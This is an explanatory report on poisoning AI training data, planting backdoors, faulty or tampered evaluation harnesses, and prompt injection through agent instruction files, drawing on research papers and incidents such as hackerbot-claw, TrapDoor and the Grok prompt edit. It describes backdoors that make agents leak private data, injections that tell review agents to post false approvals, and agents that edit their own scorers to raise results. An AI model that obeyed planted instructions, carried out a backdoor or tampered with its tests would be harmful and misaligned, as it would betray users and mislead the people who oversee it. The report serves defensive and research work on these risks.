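Pretraining data usually starts as a crawl, a large automated copy of web pages. A dataset's curators extract the plain text, remove duplicates, filter out pages that look useless and publish the rest as a release. Developers download a release, often mix it with other data or filter it again, and train on the result. If the curators later find bad data and publish a corrected version, models already trained on the old version don't change.

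*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much planted text survives this process. To avoid harming real sites, the researchers put short comments into saved copies of web pages. They then ran the pages through the tools behind Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. About 3.4% of the 181,857 pages they scanned had a comment section. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 0.13% that a randomly chosen page accepts such a comment and carries it into the finished dataset.

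Filtering removes most planted text, but not by detecting that it is harmful. The filters select whole pages based on properties such as length, language and writing quality, and pages with ordinary comments passed only slightly more often than pages with planted text, at 7.2%. Graf and colleagues estimate that an outsider who wanted 250 documents in the finished dataset would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. The true number could be higher, since some sites block automated comments in ways that can't be seen in a saved page. The study also tested only one set of filters.

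Other steps can also remove planted text. Some developers have a model rewrite their training data. In these tests, rewriting destroyed planted gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's opinions. Text in online advertisements never reached the data because text extraction left out the ads.

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued that poisoning web-scale datasets was practical. Some curators publish a list of web addresses instead of the files, so anyone who buys one of the domains after it expires can change what later users download. Carlini and colleagues also considered edits to Wikipedia. Both attacks bypass the curator's judgment because the attacker changes the source after the curator has approved it.

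### Where trusted people have influence

A curator has much better odds of poisoning a dataset than a stranger who posts comments. Whoever controls a public dataset can choose its sources, set its filter thresholds and add documents after the filters have run. The curator's advantage is an inference from how curators build datasets, because none of the experiments described here involved a maintainer abusing their position. A curator's control ends when the dataset is released, and developers who download it may filter it again.

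Contractors have more direct influence over post-training data. Companies often pay outside specialists to write or judge examples, and the datasets are small enough for one person's work to make up a noticeable share. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) name a contractor, an annotator or a dataset provider as the likely attacker. Such a person needs only a job that includes writing some of the data, not authority over the whole project. Getting that job honestly and doing it well for a while before attacking would resemble a long con, although the employer might regard it as an ordinary insider threat.

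Developers also train agents on recordings of other agents at work, which gives attackers more routes of attack. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares three. An attacker could supply poisoned recordings, or publish an already backdoored model for others to build on. The third route requires no relationship with the developer. An attacker who controls a website or tool that an agent uses while being recorded could place text there that tricks the agent into doing something harmful. The harmful action then enters the recordings as if it were a good example.

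An outside contributor to a public dataset has the least influence of these people, because someone else decides whether to accept the contribution. This review gives less protection when bad data is hard for the reviewer to recognize, and when an attacker needs only a little of it.

### How much bad data is enough

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset to try to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a particular phrase, called the trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size,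 even though 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more data and the attacker would need more documents. If the number of documents needed hardly changes with model size, larger models are easier targets, because their larger training sets give the attacker more places to put the documents.

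Souly and colleagues found much the same pattern with other behaviors. They continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that it would switch from English to German, and the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. They also fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack.

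The figure of 250 documents is for a simple behavior, producing gibberish, which the researchers chose partly because they could measure it without further training. They do not know whether more complicated behavior needs more documents. They also did not put the poisoned models through realistic post-training, so they have not shown an attack that works from beginning to end.

Experiments suggest that even fewer poisoned examples can be enough during fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues needed about 50, in datasets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples, to make Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters much more likely to answer harmful requests. The answers in the poisoned examples contained nothing harmful. GPT-3.5 also learned to give the harmless answer, but it usually didn't go on to help with the request, so the same data can be dangerous for one model and fairly harmless for another.

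Boisvert and colleagues trained agents in two settings, serving retail customers with software tools and browsing the web. They planted a backdoor meant to make the agent send a user's private information to an outside server. In the retail setting, with about 4,000 clean recordings, 40 poisoned ones had no effect, 80 had almost none, and 100 made the agent leak data in 97% of tasks. In the web setting, with about 45,000 examples, 225 poisoned examples were the fewest that had any effect, and 454 were enough for a 99% success rate. The agents did their normal tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data, so a developer who watched only task performance would not have noticed the backdoor.

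Poisoning pretraining data to control what an agent later does seems to take far more. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean post-training to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. With 0.1% of the pretraining tokens poisoned, the most successful version of the attack worked on 92.7% of test prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. A version with a different trigger reached only 10.5% on the largest model.

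In these percentages, a prompt counts as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 tries, so the rate for a single try would be lower. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the right measure because a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable for a widely used agent, but it overstates how reliably the attack would work against a single user.

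A share of 0.1% also came to about 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. When the researchers reduced the number to 2,500, using the less successful trigger, the agent ran the command on 1.4% of prompts. They trained only one model at that level, and a model with 20 times as much poison scored lower, at 0.8%, so the exact figures mean little. But the experiment is a good reason not to treat 250 documents as a universal threshold.

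In another kind of attack, the share of poisoned examples in the dataset matters more than their number. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to love a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to ordinary questions. They removed every answer that seemed to refer to the subject, but other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still came to favor it. Mixing 2,000 of these answers with 3,000 clean ones had about the same effect as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, since both datasets were 40% poisoned. Most of their experiments used a fully poisoned dataset.

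How much an attacker gains from a long con depends partly on whether poisoning a model takes a certain number of documents or a certain share of the dataset. If a few hundred documents are enough, a stranger might get them accepted, so years of useful work to earn trust would add little. If the attacker needs half a million documents, or most of a fine-tuning dataset, being the dataset's publisher helps a great deal.

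### What a reader or a filter would notice

Suppose that 250 documents in a dataset of 100 million are bad. A reviewer who reads 10,000 documents chosen at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one bad document. At a minute per document, the reading would take about four working weeks. For an even chance, the reviewer would have to read about 277,000 documents, which would take more than two years.

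A reviewer who knows where to look is much more likely to find the documents. If all 250 arrived in one update of 100,000, reading 10,000 documents from that update would reveal about 25 of them. Knowing where to look requires a record of what changed between versions, but many datasets come with only a summary.

The calculation also assumes that the reviewer would recognize a bad document, which may be the harder problem. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test of automatic filters on a set of mathematics questions containing 100 poisoned examples and 5,040 clean ones. About 2% of the examples were poisoned, so a person reading a few hundred would almost certainly have seen some. Yet most of the filter settings found none, and the best one missed more than half. The poisoned examples looked like normal mathematics questions and answers.

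Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrails, AI models that flag dangerous text. When an attacker had supplied the recordings directly, no guardrail caught more than 7.8% of the poisoned ones. The guardrail that caught 7.8% also flagged 51.8% of the clean recordings from the same retail tasks, because these normally contain addresses and credit card numbers. Whether sending such information is harmful depends on who asked for it and why, which is hard to judge from one step of a recording.

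One guardrail, AprielGuard, did better against recordings made on compromised websites. It flagged 69.3% of them with no false alarms, probably because they still contained the text that had tricked the agent. But it would have missed more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned examples, and 225 had been enough to have some effect in the earlier web experiment. On the retail tasks, AprielGuard caught only 9.7%. These guardrails were off-the-shelf products, so a filter built for the purpose might catch more.

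A better filter might still not stop the attack in *Phantom Transfer*. Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defenses applied to the dataset, some much stronger than a real defender could expect to have. In one, they told a model exactly how the attack worked and which subject it promoted, then asked it to remove suspicious examples. In another, a model rewrote every answer. None of the 11 reliably stopped the attack, though some do stop more conventional poisoning. A human reviewer who read every line of this dataset would have seen only brief, sensible answers, such as a temperature conversion or the name of a novel's author.

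### Whether the effect would last

All these researchers controlled what went into their datasets, so they knew the poisoned examples were present when training began. Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter a fixed number of documents, and Hu and colleagues assume that the poisoned examples enter the dataset at random positions. An outsider who plants poisoned examples on the web can't be sure that they will end up in a training dataset, as the 0.13% figure shows.

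The objection is weaker against a trusted curator, who could have this control over a dataset, and against the compromised websites in *Malice in Agentland*. There the attacker never touched the dataset, and each recording had to pass checks by two models, one that described its goal and another that judged its quality. Agents trained on the web recordings that passed later carried out the harmful action in about 92% of tasks, compared with 41% for agents that saw the same planted text without this training.

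Later training may weaken the effect, but the results conflict. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favored one company over a competitor. When 0.1% of the tokens were poisoned, the largest model chose the favored company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions reduced the difference to 2.6 points. It removed more of the bias from larger models than from smaller ones, which is encouraging for developers of much bigger models if the trend continues.

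Hu and colleagues found the opposite. Their backdoor survived three stages of clean post-training and was stronger in larger models. Both groups poisoned the same share of tokens, so the amount of bad data probably doesn't explain the disagreement. A likelier explanation is that the company preference could show up in many ordinary answers, so ordinary training could correct it. The agent backdoor appeared only in response to its trigger, which clean training examples never contained. Neither group tested this explanation, and their models and training methods differed in other ways.

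The results for agents that already have a backdoor fit it fairly well. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on thousands of clean examples, and the agents still leaked data in more than 90% of airline customer-service tasks and in all web tasks. These models had been trained on data that was 25% or 50% poisoned, far more than an outside contributor could probably supply. In a separate test with 5% poisoned data, the researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for completing its tasks. After three rounds, the agent completed 45.3% of its tasks, up from 35.4%, while the backdoor's success rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on finishing the task, which an agent can do while leaking data.

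### Checking the finished model

A developer who cannot find the bad documents may still find the backdoor in the trained model. Searching the model is often the only option for someone who downloads it, because its maker may not have published the training data.

Reese and colleagues describe two main methods from the US intelligence program on backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison, but the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect in large models. Trigger inversion works backward to find an input that activates the backdoor. It was arguably the more successful method in the program's competitions, but it needs much more computing power, and language models have too many possible inputs to search them all.

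Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that narrows this search. Backdoored models tend to memorize their poisoning examples, so the scanner first gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data. It then looks for text that draws an unusual amount of the model's attention or makes its output unusually predictable. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner identified 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in five.

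The scanner needs the model's files, so an outsider cannot use it on a model available only through a company's online service. Microsoft tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, so a backdoor that shifts a model's opinions or makes it write subtly flawed programs would be harder to find.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, to test what an auditor could discover. The auditor has the model's files and knows what behavior to worry about, but has no training data or clean version for comparison. Three automated search methods never recovered the planted trigger, and instead found general-purpose inputs that made models misbehave with or without a backdoor. A simpler method, trying about 24,000 candidate words one at a time,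 identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list, and a real auditor's list might not include it.

An auditor may still find signs of tampering without finding the exact trigger. Hughes and colleagues noticed that some poisoned models became easy to manipulate in general, which is a reason for suspicion. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that produced text resembling the triggers of two publicly available backdoored models, although none of that text activated the backdoors. Draganov and colleagues found that questioning a finished model sometimes revealed tampering even when every check of the dataset had missed it. These audits did worse when the behavior depended on a trigger.

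It may be easier to catch a backdoor when it activates than to find it beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple detectors used a model's internal activity to distinguish imminent misbehavior from normal operation almost perfectly, without knowing the trigger. However, researchers had planted those backdoors themselves under controlled conditions, and the detectors have to run whenever the model does.

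An attacker can alter an AI system's behavior even when its dataset and model are clean. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) altered the final output of 15 AI systems by changing only the templates and configuration files around the models. Inspecting the training data would not have revealed these changes.

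## Evaluation harnesses

Developers use test scores to help decide which models to release, buy or improve. Someone who alters an evaluation harness can change those decisions without touching the model or its training data. No maintainer is known to have done this on purpose, so the evidence comes from experiments, AI agents that interfere with their own tests, and honest mistakes.

### The parts of a harness

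A harness has four main parts. The tasks define what a model has to do and what counts as success. The environment is where the model works, such as a copy of a software project or a simulated shop. The scorer, or grader, checks the result. The report combines many such checks into the figure that people quote. A benchmark is a published set of tasks, usually with its own scorer, for comparing models.

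Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that books flights. The agent may end the test by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the test's database. A scorer that checked only the agent's message would pass an agent that had booked nothing.

Changing any part of the harness can change the score of an unchanged model. Anthropic had to lower two published results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, after it improved the program that looks for unintended solutions. The revised *Claude Opus 4.6 system card* reduces the model's best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73% and its multi-agent score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

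Those corrections were tiny, but correcting the tasks themselves can matter more. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and vetted. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Models' scores rose while their ranking stayed much the same, according to Epoch AI's announcement, relayed in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

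A faulty harness can also create a false difference between models. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a newer model that seemed better at a database task. The model tended to limit the size of its queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Much of its advantage disappeared once an Anthropic engineer fixed the defect.

### False high scores and missed warnings

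Some wrong scores overstate a model's ability. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that the makers of IQuest-Coder-V1 claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, which asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software. The model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from existing solutions. A customer who relies on such a score may waste money, but will probably find out, because the model will do worse on the customer's own work.

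Other evaluations test for dangerous abilities or behavior, so a low score is reassuring. In Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8 system card*, tests concerning chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and severe misalignment support the conclusion that catastrophic risks from releasing the model remain low. If a scorer wrongly marked successes as failures in these tests, the model would look safer than it was. No customer would complain, and people might discover the mistake only when somebody ran a different test or the model did harm.

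One altered harness would probably not determine a developer's safety conclusion, which rests on many evaluations, some of them private. This protection is weaker if the evaluations share a fault. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that many of the AI models judging Opus 4.8 came from the same family, so their agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions.

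A model may also help build its own test. Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that evaluated it, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the measurement of its abilities this way. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, another LessWrong essay, criticizes the company for largely setting this risk aside. The essay presents no evidence that Opus 4.6 altered anything improperly.

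### Agents that edit their own tests

AI agents now do some of the work of machine-learning engineers. They edit the code that trains a model, run it, look at the score and try again. If an agent can also edit the scoring program, it can raise the score by changing that program. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested how often this happens and what prevents it, using tasks in credit-risk prediction, image classification and detecting sentiment in text.

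The study looked for two kinds of cheating. In evaluator tampering, the agent changes how the harness computes or reports the score. In leakage, the training program reads test data that it should not see. Scripted attacks of both kinds were run with two language models under four sets of rules, with 120 runs per model under each set. Both models gave the same results.

| Rules | Evaluator tampering succeeded | Leakage succeeded |
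|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100% | 100% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% |
| Both protections | 0% | 0% |

To lock the evaluator, the researchers computed the official score with a clean copy of the scoring code, kept where the agent could not edit it. They wrote both the attacks and the defenses, so the perfect percentages are weak evidence of how well a lock would stop other attacks. But the results show that the two weaknesses are separate and that fixing one leaves the other open.

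Atinafu and Cohen also ran agents that they asked only to improve the score. These agents tried to tamper with the evaluator in about half the runs and never read test data during training. Locking the evaluator kept all this tampering from affecting results, but made a typical run take 25 to 31% longer.

The figure of one half needs some caution. The researchers used two agent designs equally often and got the same rate with both language models, so one design may have edited the evaluator nearly every time and the other hardly ever. They also counted any edit to the main evaluation file as an attempt, whatever its purpose. Both language models were small, and more capable ones may behave differently.

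This kind of lock protects the score from the agent under test but not from a malicious maintainer, because the maintainer supplies the supposedly clean copy.

Tampering can last longer in a self-improving agent, which repeatedly rewrites the software around its model, tests the new version and builds on the versions that do well. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) examined the published records of four such systems and one automated research system. The paper uses "harness" to mean all of this software, including the parts that run the agent, score it, record the results and choose the next version. It counts an edit as tampering if the edit breaks a rule the software should follow, for instance by recording a score the agent did not earn. The agent's intent does not matter, so the term can cover ordinary bugs.

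The auditor was an AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. It flagged at least one edit in 18.3% of rounds for AFlow, the least affected system, and in 84.6% for ADAS, the most affected. In HyperAgents, 59% of the flagged edits changed the parts that evaluate the agent. The best final agents from HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, the two systems with the longest runs, still contained an average of 5.2 and 3.5 flagged edits, respectively. Some of these edits dated from the first ten rounds of runs lasting 80 to 100 rounds.

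These rates depend on how reliable the auditor is. To measure that, the researchers had another model insert matched pairs of harmful and harmless edits into real changes. Luna found 74.9% of the harmful edits and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. The false-alarm rate is per edit, and one round can contain many edits. If a round had ten harmless edits and Luna's errors were independent, it would have about a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. Ordinary edits should cause fewer false alarms, because the harmless edits in the test closely resembled harmful ones. But the rate of 84.6% could still be well above the true figure.

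The long survival of early edits is more worrying than the exact rates. A system that selects versions by their scores is likely to keep an edit that inflates those scores, and every later version may inherit it. In the AISI incident of July 2026, by contrast, agents attacked outsiders during an evaluation but did not alter the harness.

### A benchmark provider as the attacker

Benchmarks influence training as well as measurement, because developers look for data that will raise their scores. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies what a dishonest benchmark provider could do with this incentive. BenchDoor attacks use data poisoning to plant a backdoor, without needing to alter a scorer. They rely on the developer's wish for a better score to get the poisoned data into training.

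In BenchDoor's threat model, a developer chooses training data to improve a model's score on an outside benchmark. The adversary either created or modified the benchmark, or published a separate training dataset advertised as improving results. An attack succeeds only if training on the data both raises the benchmark score and implants the backdoor. BenchDoor has to raise the score to give the developer a reason to adopt the data, whereas ordinary data poisoning usually aims to leave a model's normal performance intact.

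The study covers five scenarios. In the first, the adversary poisons the training data but not the test. In three others, the adversary poisons the test questions, and the developer trains on those questions, on new examples that an AI model has written from them, or on such examples after removing any that closely resemble the originals. Training on test questions makes a score unreliable, but developers sometimes do it, by accident or deliberately. In the last scenario, the adversary controls both the training data and the test, and the developer keeps the two separate.

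Wu and colleagues tried each scenario with two small models, of about 3 billion and 4 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions, tweet sentiment and open-ended questions. They tested 30 combinations, poisoning 2 to 10% of the source examples. The benchmark score rose in all 30, and the backdoor worked on 82.33% to 100% of new inputs meant to activate it. With an honest test, the gains ranged from 2.28 to 37.26 percentage points. The backdoor still worked at least 90.33% of the time after an AI model rewrote the examples and a filter removed close copies.

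An adversary who controlled both the data and the test could also make the poisoned data look unusually good. On the multiple-choice questions, one model's score rose from 62.76% to 99.18% and the other's from 56.06% to 99.82%. The models learned a shortcut that the adversary had built into both the training data and the test, so the scores greatly overstated their knowledge.

Two existing filters caught very few of the poisoned examples. Both look for unusual examples, and the poisoned ones tended to look more normal than the clean ones. The researchers suggest that removing the most normal-looking examples instead might help. In a separate trial, they trained models on preferences between pairs of answers, and the backdoor then worked at most 30% of the time.

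The researchers ran each combination in their experiments only once. For two of the three kinds of task, they measured the gain against a model with no extra training, so the gain does not show that the poisoned data was better than an honest dataset for the same test. They also did not study whether any developer would adopt the data, and they note that a provider's reputation may affect that choice.

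A long con could supply that reputation. Developers might try a stranger's dataset for a promised improvement, in which case the attacker would not need years of useful work first. But few people care about their score on an obscure benchmark, so an attacker who also wanted to control the test would have to create a popular benchmark or gain authority over an existing one. Either could take a long time.

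In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) ran a related experiment without changing the underlying models. They gave poisoned benchmarks to self-improving coding agents to see whether later versions would write insecure code on ordinary tasks. Hyperagents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote instructions for itself that often made it leave out a basic security check, even on new tasks that gave no hint of the flaw. The contamination often persisted when they continued the process with clean benchmarks.

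Several other security flaws they tried to induce proved unpromising early on. Attempts on the Darwin Gödel Machine failed until the researchers changed one of its internal prompts, which the attacker in their threat model could not do. Its designers had told it to make only general improvements, partly to keep it from adapting too closely to one benchmark, and this instruction seems to have protected it.

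### Honest mistakes as evidence about review

None of these experiments tested whether human reviewers would notice a deliberate change to a widely used harness. Honest mistakes provide indirect evidence, since reviewers and users could have noticed those too.

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published two audits in the spring of 2026. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes the first, which covered eight influential benchmarks for AI agents. The team's program scored about 100% on six, about 98% on another and 73% on the last, without solving any tasks. In May, Wang and colleagues reported the second, which used an automated tool called BenchJack to audit ten benchmarks. The tool found 219 distinct flaws and got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks, again without solving any tasks.

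The two oldest benchmarks in the second audit, WebArena and AgentBench, first appeared in July and August 2023. Flaws in them may have lasted almost three years, although later updates could have introduced some. SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 SWE-bench tasks, had been public for 21 months. SkillsBench had existed for only about three months, so its flaws are weaker evidence of how long a mistake can last.

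The total of 219 does not measure how severe the flaws are. An AI tool compiled the list, and many of the flaws affect only one task and barely change the overall score. A single basic design flaw is more serious because it can affect every task in a benchmark.

Fixing reported flaws was often not enough. After one round of repairs, the original methods of cheating almost stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones. The repairs cut the share of cheatable tasks by more than half in only four benchmarks. Three rounds of repair brought the share below 10% in those four, and to zero in WebArena and OSWorld. The others had weaknesses in their basic design that repairs to the code could not remove. The lead researcher, Hao Wang, told Buntz that traditional software development had an explicit design stage, which many agent benchmarks now ignore.

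Errors have also survived quality control. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to correct problems in the original SWE-bench. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported on an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, or about 138. At least 59.4% of these, about 82, had faulty tests that could reject a correct solution. The rate for the whole set is probably lower, because OpenAI chose tasks for the audit that models often failed. The errors in FrontierMath also got past the expert mathematicians who vetted its problems.

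OpenAI's choice of tasks also suggests that developers are more likely to check a harness when they expect the model to succeed, because they then have good reason to investigate its failures. In a test for dangerous abilities, developers hope the model will fail, so they have less reason to ask whether the scorer was wrong. Errors that hide dangerous abilities may therefore last longer than errors that hide useful ones, though no audit described here compared the two.

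These problems are common. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, a 2025 review, found implementation flaws in more than half of the agent benchmarks it examined and unacknowledged design weaknesses in 80%.

These findings are good evidence that benchmarks get little review, but they do not show that anyone planted an error. Harnesses are complicated software, and ordinary mistakes are enough to explain the findings. The findings also do not show how long a planted error would last. An attacker could choose an error that was especially hard to find, but it would also have to push scores in a useful direction, and a surprising score may attract attention. Automated audits such as BenchJack may catch both accidental and planted errors sooner.

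The many existing flaws also make a long con less necessary for someone who only wants a false high score. The Berkeley audits looked for ways to score too high, and flaws of that kind would not help anyone hide a dangerous ability. A maintainer's authority over the scorer would be more useful for that, especially if nobody was inclined to question a reassuring result.

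## Shared agent instructions

Since 2025, several attackers have tried to change the instructions that AI agents follow, targeting well-known companies and hobbyists. Most worked quickly, without first earning anyone's trust.

### How an agent loads its instructions

Before a language model responds, the software around it combines text from several sources into one input. The instructions in that input usually come from system prompts, repository instruction files, skills and tool descriptions.

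The company that runs an agent can give every user the same system prompt, so one edit can change the next reply to all of them. An edit to a repository instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md, takes effect in the next session of each developer who pulls the latest version of the project. It also affects any agents the project runs automatically, for example to review pull requests.

Users install skills themselves. *ClawHavoc*, a report by Antiy CERT, a Chinese security company's response team, describes a typical skill as containing a small data file, an instruction document called SKILL.md and sometimes a few scripts. Agents commonly read a short summary of each installed skill and load the full document only when a task requires it.

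Tool descriptions are the least visible of the four. Many AI assistants connect to outside services through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A program called an MCP server gives the assistant tools, such as one for sending email, and a written description of each. The model reads the descriptions to decide which tool to use and how. A change to a skill or an MCP server affects whoever installs or updates it, which may be anywhere from zero to thousands of people.

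An agent generally treats text in its instruction files as guidance because of where the text is, without checking who wrote it. This makes the files attractive targets for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text for an AI system to read and obey as an instruction. A careful model can ignore commands in a web page or a bug report, since it has no reason to obey them, but it is supposed to follow its instruction files.

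Skills, like instruction files, can do harm without containing code that a scanner would flag. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill can misuse an agent's access to files, commands and stored passwords without a conventional exploit. The agent does the harm with permissions its owner gave it. However, many of the attackers described below also used ordinary malware, which scanners can find.

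### Attacks on agents that read project files

Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw searched public projects for automated processes that would run a stranger's code. It described itself as an autonomous research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. *hackerbot-claw*, Sharma's (2026) analysis for StepSecurity, lists seven targets, including projects at Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. The worst damage was to Trivy, the security scanner through which attackers reached LiteLLM a few weeks later. The attacker stole a credential from Trivy and used it to make the project private and delete years of releases.

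Most of this was conventional hacking, but two of the targets had AI agents that read text from strangers, and hackerbot-claw tried to take control of those agents.

One target was ambient-code/platform, a project that uses Claude Code to review pull requests. On 28 February hackerbot-claw proposed replacing the 109 lines of documentation in the project's CLAUDE.md with instructions for the reviewing agent to alter another file, commit the change and post a false approval. The attack did not require anyone to accept the pull request, because the review process fetched the proposed version of the project and the agent loaded the attacker's file as if it were the project's own guidance. A second pull request disguised similar instructions as ordinary review policy.

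The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognized both attempts and warned the maintainers in its reviews. The second review took 89 seconds and cost 39 cents. The project had limited the agent to reading pull requests and issues and posting comments. The agent could have posted the false approval if the attack had fooled it, but it could not have changed any files.

In its first review, the agent also warned that if the file were merged, every later Claude Code session on the project would read the same instructions, and some of those sessions might have permission to change the code. Even a short edit to an instruction file can therefore do a lot of harm, which is one reason to require a maintainer's approval for it.

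The other target was Datadog. In *When an AI agent came knocking*, Datadog engineers Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper report that an automated reviewer flagged the first malicious pull request 33 seconds after it opened on 27 February. The reviewer uses language models to classify proposed changes as benign or malicious. By the time it raised the alert, the attacker's command had already run on Datadog's build system and failed. A second attempt 18 minutes later succeeded, and the attacker added a harmless change on a separate branch, a parallel copy of the project's code. Datadog's settings prevented any change to the main branch or release markers, and the attack exposed no critical secrets. The company merged a fix about 11 hours after the first pull request.

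Those two attempts were aimed at the build system. About two hours after the first, hackerbot-claw targeted an AI agent that assigns incoming bug reports to Datadog's teams. It filed two reports containing prompt injections, one meant to make the agent relabel every open report and the other to make it edit the file that lists who reviews which code. The agent, which also used Claude, ignored both injections and kept sorting reports. Hamsen and colleagues add that even if the injections had worked, the agent could not have reached sensitive secrets or changed any code.

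The two projects' agents therefore resisted all four attempts, but this is weak evidence that agents in general are safe. The attacks were crude, and some included the attacker's own name. Hamsen and colleagues cite an Anthropic estimate that an attacker with 100 attempts has a 21.7% chance of success against Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance against the older Sonnet 4.5. An automated attacker can easily make 100 attempts. More than 10,000 public workflows were using the same Claude component when Datadog's engineers wrote.

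The attack became widely known on 1 March, when StepSecurity published its analysis. Robinson (2026) warned open-source projects the same day in *Active Exploitation of Weak GitHub Actions Configurations*.

A different group of attackers combined malware with instruction files. The Hacker News (2026) describes TrapDoor, a campaign that the security company Socket investigated. From 22 May, the attackers published at least 34 malicious packages on the main registries for JavaScript, Python and Rust. The packages stole passwords, cloud credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Several also left instruction files for Claude Code and Cursor, another coding tool, on the victim's computer. Hidden text in these files was meant to make an agent search for secrets and send them to the attackers, on the pretext of a security check. Uninstalling the package might not remove such a file, so an agent could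 keep following it.

The TrapDoor attackers also proposed files like these to popular AI projects, including LangChain, Langflow and Browser Use, through ordinary pull requests. Socket thinks they were probably testing whether such files could get in that way. The Hacker News mentions no project that accepted one. The agent in AISI's July 2026 test tried something similar when it planted instructions for coding tools on a real project's pages.

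### Instructions that a company ships

Anyone can propose a change to a public project's instruction file, but normally only people with internal access can change a company's system prompt. In May 2025, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, found that this restriction was not enough to prevent unauthorized changes.

Users of the social network X were the first to notice that Grok was answering questions about unrelated subjects, such as a baseball player's salary, with remarks about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the odd replies stopped within a few hours, but that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

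xAI then posted a statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, saying that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The company said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed the existing review process for prompts. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

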